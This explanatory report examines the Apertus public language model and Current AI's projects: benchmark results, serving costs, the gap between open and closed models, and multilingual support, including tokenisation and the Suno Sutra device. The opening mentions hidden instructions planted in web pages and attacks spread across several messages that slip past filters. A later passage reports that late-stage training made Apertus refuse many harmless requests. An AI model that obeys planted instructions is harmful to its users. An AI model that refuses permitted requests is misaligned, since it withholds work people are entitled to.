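The Apertus team's published tests are only a partial substitute, because they cover the model but not the product around it. A good safety filter could make Alpha Chat safer than Apertus alone, but tools could make it less safe, since a web page the chatbot reads may contain hidden instructions meant to change its behaviour. A useful evaluation would also include long conversations, because a filter that checks each message separately could miss an attack spread over several messages. According to EPFL's summary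 of its researchers' study of AI agents, the biggest risks may come from carefully planned conversations rather than single malicious prompts.

Current AI and its project partners currently develop and operate Alpha Chat. EPFL states that it does not run the service or manage users' data. The launch coverage does not name anyone who will maintain the chatbot after the 12-month sprint, which will end in late spring 2027 if it began with the seven-week build.

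Someone will have to maintain the chatbot. Developers regularly find security faults in the open-source packages it depends on, and a new version of one part can stop another from working. The model will also change, since CSCS says the Apertus team plans regular updates over the coming years. Each update could alter how the chatbot responds to its system prompt or uses its tools, so the operators would need to test it again. With ten contributors, each could easily assume that another is doing this work.

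Some model builders at the EPFL meeting warned that shared infrastructure takes sustained, coordinated effort, while others thought better tools could solve much of the problem. Better tools might reduce the work for Alpha Chat, but it would still need money for chips. AI Potluck promises "AI built and owned by the public". That fairly describes the code, which anyone can copy and keep, but the running service belongs to its operators.

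## How well a public model performs and what it costs to serve

People can hold a public model like Apertus to at least three standards. One is the frontier, which in December 2026 means closed models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Another is the best open-weight model, because a government could use that for free instead of paying to train its own. The lowest is whether the model does a particular job well enough, such as translating official letters. Apertus falls well short of the frontier and of the best open-weight models, but some organisations already find it good enough for their work.

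### The first release

When the Swiss team released Apertus in September 2025, the larger version did worse on knowledge and reasoning than two open-weight models of about the same size, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Both were at least nine months old. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Apertus got 70% of the answers right and Llama got 88%, according to a later technical report by EPFL and its partners.

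The comparison on the first model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, was less informative. It used tests of general language understanding on which Llama 3.1 averaged 65.4 with 8 billion weights and 67.3 with 70 billion. Because a model nearly nine times the size scored only about two points higher, the tests cannot show much about the difference between two large models.

Early users criticized Apertus harshly, and some called it "unusable", according to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with Apertus, told Swissinfo that the model was already about two years behind the best American ones when it launched.

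### What version 1.5 added

Apertus 1.5, from July 2026, is the first version with more training rather than a new model. The 70B version learned from another 2 trillion tokens and the 8B version from another 4 trillion. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) lists the main additions:

- The context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, grew fourfold to 262,144 tokens. That is roughly 200,000 English words.
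- An optional thinking mode lets the model write out intermediate steps before it answers.
- The model accepts images as well as text. Software divides each picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and replaces every block with a code, which the model processes like a word. Audio works in a similar way but is still experimental.

The technical report compares the 70B version with its predecessor and several other models on 19 tests, with thinking mode off. Five of them give a fair impression of the results, in percent:

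| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B (fully open) | Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 78.7 |
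| Short programs (MBPP) | 44.8 | 61.4 | 68.8 | 75.4 | 69.6 |

Apertus 1.5 beat the first version on all 19 tests, and the gain in following instructions brought it close to the best models in the table. It remains weak at difficult reasoning. It scored 32% on the science questions, which is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four possible answers.

Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 4 each beat Apertus 1.5 on 17 of the 19 tests, including one on knowledge about Switzerland. Llama 3.3 was nineteen months old by then, and Gemma 4 has less than half as many weights, so it should also be cheaper to run. EPFL and its partners acknowledge that the 70B model "trails the strongest open-weight contemporaries on most axes". The Swiss AI Initiative's website for Apertus is less candid, describing the model as "competitive with top open models at an equivalent scale".

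Openness does not fully explain the gap. OLMo 3.1 is fully open and less than half the size of Apertus 1.5, but it beat Apertus on 12 of the 19 tests. OLMo's developers concentrated on English, while Apertus covers over a thousand languages, which probably lowered its scores on tests that are mostly in English. K2-V2, another fully open model with 70 billion weights, scored 88% on MMLU and 54% on the science questions, so a team that publishes its data can match Llama 3.3 on knowledge.

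The gains may also be smaller than the headline results suggest. The team used 37 tests to guide its work on how the model answers, and set aside six others that it never consulted when choosing between versions. Over the later stages of training, the 70B model's average score rose by 9.0 points on the 37 tests and by 3.2 on the other six. Part of the difference arose because none of the six covers chat or following instructions, where the model improved most. Some of it probably arose because the team kept the changes that helped on the tests it was watching.

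Thinking mode gives mixed results. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for American school pupils, it raised the 70B model's score from 15% to 28%, while the thinking version of OLMo 3.1 reached 80%. On one programming test, it lowered the score from 89% to 60%. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's model card, the model cannot call tools in thinking mode. A chatbot that relies on tools, such as Alpha Chat, would have to choose between tools and thinking mode for each request.

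### Apertus at work

The Swiss digital agency Liip has tested Apertus with real users of ZüriCityGPT, its chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich. The software searches the city's website and gives the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. One public version uses Apertus, and the other uses GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna is the smallest model in an OpenAI family from July 2026, so it is a cheap commercial model rather than a frontier one.

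An automatic system scores each answer from 1 to 6, and Liip counts anything above 3 as good. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports that 40% of the answers from Apertus 1.0 were good in the first half of 2026. Apertus 1.5 reached 59% in its first three weeks, and Luna reached 87% over two weeks. Apertus also scored lower for faithfulness to the city's documents, at 0.56 compared with 0.84 for Luna.

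The share of answers that were at least acceptable fell from 92% to 87% with the new version. A possible reason appears in a separate test by Liip, which put the same 20 questions to both versions. When asked for the mayor's name, Apertus 1.0 named the previous mayor and scored 3, while Apertus 1.5 replied that the documents did not contain the name and scored 2. Most residents would probably prefer an honest refusal to a wrong name, so some of the decline is a result of how the system awards points. But excessive caution is also a problem. The technical report found that the last stages of training made both sizes of Apertus refuse many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

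The comparison with Luna also reflects differences in how the two versions were set up. The Apertus version uses a different search component, which ranked population statistics from 2010 to 2013 above current ones. It also seems to struggle when a question and the documents are in different languages. Apertus scored 6 when someone asked in German how old the city was, and 2 for the same question in English. Liip also gave Apertus half as much text from the city's website, because its tokens cost about four times as much as Luna's.

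Liip concludes that the two systems' answers are equivalent on most questions, and 12 of the 20 identical questions ended in a tie. But the 27-point difference on real traffic is better evidence because it covers some 500 answers. A city choosing a chatbot would also have to judge the whole system, including its weaker search component. Josef Kruckenberg, who leads Liip's work on generative AI, told Swissinfo that the company had not used Apertus in client projects because the model did not seem ready.

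Translation suits the model better. The canton of Ticino uses the smaller Apertus to translate administrative documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Artificialy, which developed the tool, fine-tuned the model on human translations. In the company's tests, this raised the model's score from 90% to 94%, compared with 91.4% for Meta's much larger Llama Scout, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The company was testing its own product, and it didn't fine-tune Llama, which might also have improved. Still, the result shows that a modest model can be good enough for a narrow task when it is carefully fine-tuned.

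Agents are more demanding because they carry out several steps on their own, such as comparing flights and booking one. Liip (2026) uses Apertus 1.5 for an internal agent that searches a project's records and drafts tickets for its developers. But Damiano Binaghi, head of deep learning at Artificialy, told Swissinfo that Apertus had not reached the level of other open-weight models on agent tasks.

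### How far open models are behind closed ones

Estimates of the gap between the best open-weight and closed models usually give it in months. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published a simple version of the calculation on 3 December:

lag = T − t(s)

An open model's lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index combining several tests to the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi's lag was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, lagged by 177 days.

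The lag depends on the date as well as the models. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The formula also leaves out the difference in ability. Claude Fable 5.2 was 31 points ahead of Kimi in December. Companies may have had better models that they hadn't released, which would make the true lag longer.

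Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap was equivalent to 8 points on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, with length measured by how long people need to do them. For closed models, that length doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can manage tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about seven hours.

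The choice of tests affects the measured lag more than the choice of formula. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag is 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 for judging photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are.

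Forecasts based on trends are also unreliable. In June, Jamie Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a falling line on a popular index to predict that the gap would close on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average gap over 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of three months.

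### Why this lag says little about Apertus

The models that lag only slightly come almost entirely from companies that publish weights but not training data. Nathan Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in this group. Its examples of developers that also release data and code are EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face and Marin, none of which made the models behind these estimates. A company that does not disclose its data can use licensed or legally doubtful material that the Swiss team rules out.

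Apertus 1.5 lags much further behind. It came out nineteen months after Llama 3.3 and still lost to it on most tests, so it trails other free models by longer than Kimi trails the frontier. The claim that "open models are three months behind" therefore greatly understates how far behind Switzerland is.

Computing power for the main training run does not seem to be the reason. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations in a training run as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For the larger Apertus 1.5, that is 6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion, or about 7 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026 and which scores almost as high as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot thus made a far stronger model with slightly less computation.

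The design is probably part of the explanation. Kimi is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only a small share of its weights for each token, so it can have many more weights for the same amount of calculation. Apertus uses all of its weights for every token. Data and later training also matter, as do experiments, which may use a lot of computing that the estimate leaves out. A bigger Swiss supercomputer would help, but a better design and training method might help more.

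### Whether Apertus has to compete

Imanol Schlag said that Apertus was meant not to compete with private frontier models but to provide "trustworthy, transparent AI that organizations big and small can build upon", according to CSCS (2026). This is a sensible aim for a university project. Ticino's migration office handles personal documents in several languages, and control over where they go matters more to it than a higher mathematics score. Researchers who need to know exactly what data a model was trained on can't use Kimi, however well it performs.

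The statement is less convincing as a reason not to worry about other free models. An office that only wants privacy can run Gemma 4 on its own machines and get better answers with less hardware. The case for Apertus then rests on its documented data and its treatment of people who opted out, which not every user cares about. Its use so far suggests that some do. Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred derived models.

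The Swiss team supplies a model for developers to build on, but Current AI's Alpha Chat is a chatbot for the public, so people will compare it with whatever free chatbot is already on their phone. They may accept somewhat worse answers in return for more control over their data, but probably not for long if they use it for homework or programming. The next version of Apertus, which might narrow the gap, is due in 2027.

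The "good enough" standard becomes easier to meet over time for any fixed task. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, observes that costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a job, while the best closed models are used for more valuable jobs. A public provider could therefore offer cheaply what was expensive a year or two earlier. It would always miss the newest uses, but many public services do not need them.

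### What it costs to serve ten million people

If 10 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, they would use 100 billion tokens a day in total. At an illustrative price of $0.50 per million tokens, the bill would be $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year.

Ten thousand tokens is less conversation than it sounds. A chatbot normally sends the model the whole conversation again with every new message. If a question has 50 tokens and an answer 250, eight exchanges add up to 8,800 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Input therefore makes up about four fifths of the total, which matters because hosts charge more for output:

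C = U × (I × pᵢ + O × pₒ) / 1,000,000

Here C is the daily cost, U is the number of users, I and O are each user's daily input and output tokens, and pᵢ and pₒ are the prices per million tokens. Infomaniak, a Swiss cloud company, charges $0.87 for input and $3.10 for output, according to AI Model Intelligence's *Apertus v1.5 70B*. If each person uses 8,000 input and 2,000 output tokens a day, the average price is about $1.32 per million tokens and the annual bill is $48 million.

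Heavier use changes the cost far more than the choice of host does. The Swiss AI Initiative says that the reasoning in thinking mode can be several times as long as the visible answer. If reasoning makes the output four times as long, the bill more than doubles. An agent costs even more because it sends its growing record of work back to the model at every step. A 30-step task that averages 30,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per step uses 915,000 tokens and costs about $0.83. Although that is a low price for a completed task, it is expensive for a free service to provide.

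| Use by 10 million people | Tokens a day | Cost a day | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat at the illustrative $0.50 | 100 billion | $50,000 | $18 million |
| Chat at Infomaniak's prices | 100 billion | $132,000 | $48 million |
| Chat in thinking mode, with four times the output | 160 billion | $318,000 | $116 million |
| Chat, plus one agent task a day for one person in ten | About 1 trillion | $961,000 | $351 million |

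Serving ordinary chat would take more than half of Current AI's annual budget if it spread its funding commitments over five years. Serving agents would use up nearly all of those commitments in one year. A government could afford a free public chatbot for ten million people, but free access to agents would require limits on each person's use.

A large operator could probably beat Infomaniak's prices. Apertus performs about 140 billion calculations for each token, one multiplication and one addition per weight. A hundred billion tokens a day is an average of 1.16 million a second. An Nvidia H100 chip can do nearly 1,000 trillion calculations a second in theory, and perhaps 30% of that in practice, so about 540 chips could handle the average load. The operator would need twice as many at busy times. At $2 per chip per hour, 1,080 chips cost about $19 million a year, close to the illustrative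 figure. This is optimistic because chips generate text less efficiently than they read it, and because the estimate leaves out staff and support.

Apertus is expensive to run for its ability because its design requires many calculations per token. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it needs less than a twentieth of the calculations Apertus does. In the Apertus team's tests, Nemotron still scored higher on general knowledge, science and short programs, though it was clearly worse at following instructions. Long documents add to the cost. The recommended setup for the larger Apertus spreads it over four chips to fit its full context window of 262,144 tokens, and Infomaniak lists it with only 100,000.

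### What falling prices would change

Mozilla, using data from Epoch AI and others, calculates that the price of the cheapest model matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year (60^(12/45) ≈ 3). If the same trend held for Apertus, the $48 million bill would drop to $16 million after one year and a little over $5 million after two.

The trend tracks the price of a given level of ability, and much of the fall came from smaller models reaching that level. An operator that kept running the same model would not get this saving. A model with 70 billion weights needs as many calculations per token next year as it does now, so its price can fall only as fast as chips and software improve.

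Apertus has already produced this kind of saving. The 8B version of Apertus 1.5 came ten months after the 70B version of Apertus 1.0 and beat it on 15 of the 19 tests, with about a ninth of the calculations per token. If the price fell in proportion to model size, an operator satisfied with the older model's performance could have cut the $48 million to roughly $5.5 million by switching. But two of the four tests the smaller model lost measure multilingual and Swiss knowledge, so switching could hurt the users a public service most needs to reach.

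Prices can also rise. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in the list price of an open model. Users expect more as models improve, and a provider that spends each year's savings on a more capable model or longer answers will have the same bill as before.

### Running on donated chips

The Public AI Inference Utility currently covers this cost for most people who try Apertus outside a company or university. It offered version 1.5 the day that version was released. Anyone can use the 8B model without logging in, while the 70B model requires a free account. This is a sensible way to ration donated computing, because casual visitors get the model that costs less to run.

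The utility runs on its partners' machines, and Public AI now lists eight organisations that provide models or computing, including the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany. The same system helps host ALIA and EuroLLM, a European model, so several public models can share one service instead of each needing its own.

With several partners, the service can keep running when one is unavailable. If Jülich shuts down its machines for maintenance, the software can send requests to another partner, provided that partner has already installed the model and has spare chips. This is harder with a new release such as Apertus 1.5, which initially required each host to set up a modified version of the standard serving software. Answers may also vary slightly between hosts. The Apertus team found that its two serving programs did not produce identical numbers, so it avoided mixing them within a set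 of test results.

The greater risk is a shortage that affects everyone at once. Public computing centres exist mainly for research, and companies can sell spare chips when demand is high. Donors are therefore most likely to cut back when computing is scarce, which may also be when the public most needs a free service. A paying customer can have a contract that guarantees a level of service and compensation if the host falls short, but a gift normally comes with neither. An hour's interruption is a nuisance for someone trying out a chatbot, but a benefits office that relied on the service would have to send people home.

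CSCS limits its own inference service for Apertus 1.5 to its users and the Swiss academic community, which makes demand easier to predict but excludes most of the public. The utility could instead stay open to everyone and pay for a reserve to use when donations fall short. At Infomaniak's prices, ordinary chat for 100,000 daily users would cost about $480,000 a year, less than the average grant in Current AI's first round.

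## Languages that commercial models serve badly

Current AI made languages its first focus. A chatbot that is worse than the leading models in English could still be the best one available to people who don't speak English. The Next Web gave the example of a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant but can't look it up because AI barely works in her language. English dominates the big models, and Bdeir argues that this leaves most of the world's cultures out of AI entirely.

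The claim that commercial models serve the world's languages badly is much stronger when counting languages than when counting speakers. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have so little digital text that no commercial model can work well in them. But the great majority of people speak at least one of a few hundred languages, and leading models now handle many of the largest ones well. How well models cover culture is harder to measure, since a model can produce good Hindi but little accurate information about how people farm in a particular district.

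### How far the gap has narrowed

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, a report published with that model in February 2025, gives scores for two earlier models on the MMLU exam. Professional translators had put the questions into 14 languages. The results for English and four Indian and African languages, in percent, were:

| Language | GPT-4o | Points behind English | o1 | Points behind English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
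| English | 89 | – | 92 | – |
| Hindi | 81 | 8 | 88 | 4 |
| Bengali | 80 | 9 | 87 | 5 |
| Swahili | 77 | 12 | 85 | 7 |
| Yoruba | 62 | 27 | 75 | 17 |

The gap with English shrank by about half in Hindi and by more than a third in Yoruba from one model to the next. GPT-5 scored about 80% in Yoruba that August. All three models are now old, and their successors have probably narrowed the gap further. The claim that AI barely speaks Hindi is out of date, at least for written questions.

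The test is generous, however. A model only has to read Yoruba and pick one of four answers, so it could score well without being able to write a natural sentence in the language. The questions also come from an American exam that covers topics such as US history. And Yoruba is one of Africa's largest languages, with tens of millions of speakers.

*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge, logic and mathematics in 17 African languages. It found a large gap between English and the African languages, and another between closed and open models. The best open model it tested, Google's Gemma 2 27B, achieved 63% of GPT-4o's performance. Both models date from 2024, so the figure may have changed, but it suggests a difficulty for Current AI, because open models were furthest behind in the languages where a public alternative would be most useful.

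### Why models do worse in some languages

The most basic cause is a lack of text. A language model learns from trillions of words, and most words on the web are in a few languages. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but none of the 34 most used online is indigenous to the continent, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). People may speak a language all day and still type in English or French. Bdeir said at an event in Delhi that she, her mother and her sisters are native Arabic speakers but message each other in English because Arabic voice recognition was never good enough. Habits like theirs leave less Arabic text for the next model to learn from.

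The text that does exist is often poor. Programs that sort web pages by language can confuse a small language with a larger related one, and some pages are machine translations full of errors. Even a grammatical human translation of a news article describes the events and institutions that interested its original readers. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025), a survey of five years of research, calls for datasets originally written in African languages. For some Indigenous languages, missionaries' Bible translations become training data, as Bdeir noted in remarks reported by The Next Web. A model trained mostly on a Bible translation would have seen few words for modern subjects such as bank accounts or vaccines.

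Developers also have few ways to find out how badly a model performs. CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that works on language access, agrees that creating data is one of the main bottlenecks for African languages but argues that data alone is not enough. Without evaluations, funders cannot tell which languages need help most or how much data would make a real difference. The shortage affects Asian languages too. *Chatbot for Minority Languages* describes a model called SUTRA, from the startup Two AI, which covered 33 languages. The multilingual version of MMLU tested only 11 of them. (SUTRA has no connection with Suno Sutra, Current AI's device.)

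### What tokenisation does to price and context

A language model reads and writes tokens, and the same sentence can take many more of them in one language than in another. Before training the model, developers run a program to build its vocabulary of tokens. A common method starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. The program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample, adds it to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. If most of the sample is English, common English words soon become single tokens. Words in a script that is rare in the sample may never occur often enough to be merged into single tokens, and so remain in small pieces.

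Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages, has its own script, and each character takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter. The table compares a short sentence in both languages, assuming a tokeniser that has learned common English words but no combinations for the Ethiopian script. It uses the output price for Apertus at the Swiss host Infomaniak, $3.10 per million tokens, and the 262,144-token context window of Apertus 1.5.

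| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The clinic opens tomorrow. | ክሊኒኩ ነገ ይከፈታል። |
| Bytes | 26 | 38 |
| Tokens | 5 | 38 |
| Cost of writing a million such sentences | $15.50 | $118 |
| Sentences that fit in the context window | 52,400 | 6,900 |

The Amharic sentence is only about one and a half times as long in bytes, but it needs 7.6 times as many tokens. An Amharic speaker would pay 7.6 times as much for the same answer and could give the model less than a seventh as much text. The answer would also take longer to appear, because the model generates one token at a time.

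This is the worst case. Most current tokenisers have learned at least some combinations for the larger non-Latin scripts. Languages written in the Latin alphabet, such as Swahili, are penalised less because they share letters and many word fragments with English. Developers can also reduce the penalty by including more languages in the sample. *Chatbot for Minority Languages* reports that SUTRA's tokeniser produced less than half as many tokens as GPT-4's for Hindi and Korean, and slightly fewer than GPT-4o's, so OpenAI had removed much of the penalty for these two languages by the time it released GPT-4o. The Apertus team chose a tokeniser from the French company Mistral partly because it treated languages more evenly than the alternatives.

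A better tokeniser does not guarantee better answers. GPT-4 scored higher than SUTRA on MMLU in both Hindi and Korean, despite using more than twice as many tokens. Tokenisation directly affects cost and speed, but answer quality depends more on the training data and the model.

### What it means to support a language

Developers often say that a model "supports" a language without specifying what the model can do in that language. They may mean that the training data included some text in the language, or that the model can hold a conversation in it, which is a much higher standard.

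EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*, which announced Apertus before its release, originally described the model's "fluency" in over 1,000 languages. An editor's note says that EPFL changed the word to "capability" because the team had deliberately trained the model on data from over 1,000 languages and it was stronger in many languages usually neglected in AI. "Capability" is safer but still vague, since it could mean anything from recognising a few words to writing a letter.

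According to the announcement, the training data includes more than 1,500 languages. That is about a fifth of the world's languages, so the announcement's reference to "content from all languages and cultures" is an overstatement. The non-English 40% of the text averages about 4 billion tokens per language, but web text is very unevenly distributed, so German or French will have far more than most African languages.

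The Apertus team used examples in 149 languages for post-training, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. This is at most a tenth of the languages in the original data. Some of what the model learns in one language carries over to others, so it may follow a request in a language outside the 149. But it may also reply in English or simply continue the user's text, and the user can't know in advance which it will do.

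Hernández-Cano and colleagues added examples of Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, to Apertus's post-training data. They reported that the larger Apertus model translated between German and Romansh better than Llama 3.3 70B, although Llama was clearly ahead on general knowledge. Roughly 60,000 people speak Romansh, so a good result does not require a large population. It does seem to require someone to prepare the data, and Romansh has the support of a rich state and several public institutions. The result is therefore weak evidence about the other thousand languages.

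Support also depends on whether people type or speak. In February 2026, Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology unit, handled 22 languages in speech and another 14 only in text. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, gave the total of 36 in a session published as Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026). The 14 text-only languages are of no use to someone who cannot read. In October, Bhashini and the Indian Institute of Science announced models that read text aloud in Sourashtra, a minority language, according to Odisha Diary's *BHASHINI and IISc Bangaluru* (2026). They could help a clinic record announcements, but a Sourashtra speaker could not use them to ask a question.

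A model that handles a language well can still lack the words that matter most locally. Nag said India had about 1.6 million place names that nobody had yet digitised. A speech model might correctly transcribe every ordinary word in a farmer's request for a weather forecast but get the village's name wrong, which would spoil the request. A useful claim that a model supports several languages would specify the task and the model's score on it in each language.

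### How Suno Sutra works

Suno Sutra is Current AI's main attempt to address these problems with its own product. It is a handheld device with a microphone, camera and screen. Current AI built it with Bhashini and unveiled it at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 20 February 2026. It runs without an internet connection, so it could work in places with no signal, and users' questions stay on the device.

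The prototype contains a Jetson, a compact computer that Nvidia makes for running AI in machines such as robots. Andrew Tergis, the lead engineer, said the software did not depend on it and could run on other hardware. Tergis demonstrated an application for people with impaired vision, which answers spoken questions about their surroundings:

1. The user presses a button and asks a question, and the camera takes a picture.
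2. A speech recognition model turns the question into text in the user's language.
3. A translation model turns that text into English.
4. A language model that accepts images reads the English question, looks at the picture and writes an answer in English.
5. The translation model puts the answer into the user's language.
6. A text-to-speech model reads it aloud.

This design lets the device cover 22 languages with a language model that only has to be good at English. It also avoids most of the tokenisation penalty in the language model, which would otherwise slow a small chip considerably. To add another language, developers need speech and translation models for it but do not have to change the language model. For Sourashtra, Bhashini's models could be some of these.

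Mistakes accumulate across the device's five processing steps. If each step handled 95% of questions correctly, and any mistake spoiled the answer, the device would answer about 77% of questions correctly (0.95⁵). The real figure could be higher, because a language model can often infer the meaning of a badly transcribed question.

Translation into English can also lose meaning. Nag, who grew up speaking Bengali, recalled that Bengali uses the same verb for eating and drinking, and that children who translated it literally at school were laughed at. A good translation model would handle that example, but the language model would still rely on what it had learned about the world in English.

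Abhishek Singh, the summit's lead organiser, gave an example from a film about tribal women in Jharkhand who label images for an American company. One of them marked a worm as "not a pest", and her manager told her she was wrong. She knew from her local forest that the worm ate only dying leaves and so helped the plant. A device could translate her question into English and the answer back perfectly, and still tell her, as her manager did, that the worm is a pest. The speech pipeline addresses the gap in languages much better than the gap in cultures that Bdeir describes.

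To fit all the models on the device, Bhashini's engineers quantised them, which means storing each weight less precisely to save memory. The smaller Apertus would shrink from 16 gigabytes to 4 if each weight took half a byte instead of the usual two. Quantisation usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Shailendra Pal Singh of Bhashini said the team had reached a point where they could do it without losing any accuracy, a claim that also appears in Rest of World's *Open-source AI hardware could weaken Big Tech’s grip on AI*. Neither account includes test results. An average across languages could also hide a loss in the smaller ones, so testing the claim would require a separate score for each of the 22 languages.

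### A demonstration, not yet a product

The public evidence that Suno Sutra works consists of demonstrations. On stage in Delhi, the device correctly identified three brands of chocolate bar and answered questions in Hindi and English. Hindi is the best-resourced Indian language, so the demonstration is little evidence of how well the device works in the other 21. ImpactAlpha's *India is a testing ground for ‘good AI’ infrastructure and inclusive applications* describes another example, in which a farmer shows the device a bottle of crop treatment and asks in Hindi when to spray again. The device recommends waiting three to five days, but the article does not say whether that was right for the product.

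Bdeir told the audience that the project had taken six weeks, "maybe closer to five weeks". That is fast for a working prototype but left little time for testing. No account from the summit or the following months mentions a field trial, price, battery life or number of devices produced.

It is also unclear how much of the device is open. Rest of World reported after the launch that Current AI and Bhashini planned to publish the full designs and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub. By July, The Next Web described the device as open source but did not list what the partners had released. A workshop could build the casing and electronics from published designs, but it would also need the weights of the speech and translation models, and permission to use them, for the device to recognize and translate speech.

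Current AI and Bhashini are leaving part of the next stage to other developers. In June they launched the VYOMA Innovation Challenge with Kalpa Impact, which had coordinated their collaboration. Asianet Newsable carried a government statement that 20 shortlisted teams would receive developer kits and technical advice, and that winners might get to deploy their work with government departments. Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Vyoma Frugal AI Innovation Challenge* lists total prize money of up to 80 lakh (8 million) rupees, about $83,000, and a deadline of 5 July.

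The grant-listing site fundsforNGOs describes the device as "intentionally incomplete", a reference system for others to redesign. This is a reasonable way to develop open hardware, and it resembles Bdeir's earlier work at littleBits. But it means the farmer in the opening example still has no device to buy or borrow.

Bhashini's online service has a much longer record. Nag said it ran about 15 million inferences a day on 200 graphics chips. An inference here is one run of one model, and a spoken question like those in the demonstration needs at least four runs of Bhashini's speech and translation models. The daily total would therefore cover fewer than 4 million such questions, still far more use than Current AI has reported for any of its own products.

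The service began in 2023 with the same shortage of data that holds back other languages. Nag's team sent translators to many places to create digital text by hand. The government also asks the public to help through BhashaDaan, or "language donation". Apolitical, a platform for public servants, explains that volunteers use their phones to read sentences aloud, write down what they hear, translate text or type out words from an image. Volunteers make data cheap to collect, but people speak more clearly when reading from a screen than when arguing in a market, and a speech model has to recognise both kinds of speech.

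### The Masakhane grant

Current AI works on African languages through a grant to the Masakhane African Languages Hub, one of the four organisations it funded in June. The money is for datasets in more than 50 languages. The hub belongs to the Masakhane Research Foundation, which grew out of a network of African language researchers.

In January, the hub had already invited proposals for its programme of datasets in 50 languages, which Google.org and other funders support. Current AI's grant probably supports the same programme, although the press coverage does not connect the two. The hub pays other groups to collect data. The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap* says that nonprofits, social enterprises and research institutions with a base or presence in Africa could apply. In an earlier round in 2025, the hub shortlisted 93 applicants from 22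 countries but made only four awards, so there seem to be many more groups willing to do this work than there is money for.

Local groups are better placed to collect the data that *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* says is missing. They can find speakers of different ages and dialects, record them talking about ordinary subjects and have other speakers check the transcripts. Developers could use the recordings to train speech recognition, and the transcripts to train or adapt language models. If the groups keep some of the material out of training, it can also be used to test the models, which would help with the shortage of evaluations.

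The sums are small for so many languages. Current AI has not published the size of this grant, but its four grants averaged $800,000. Divided among 50 languages, that would be $16,000 each, before the hub's own costs. A grant of that size could pay for a modest collection of recordings in each language or a good one in a few. The other funders' money may cover the shortfall. CLEAR Global also supports research on how accuracy improves with more data, which would help the hub decide whether to spread its money across many languages or concentrate it on a few.

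### Whether large companies will close the gap anyway

Large companies are already improving their models in many of these languages, so Current AI's work could prove unnecessary. OpenAI's scores in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba rose quickly without help from a public alternative. Companies also pay for open data. Microsoft and Google.org launched LINGUA Africa with the Gates Foundation and the Masakhane hub, according to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*. In September 2026, Nvidia helped Bodhan AI, a centre at the technical university IIT Madras, release open speech and translation models for Indian languages, according to Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026).

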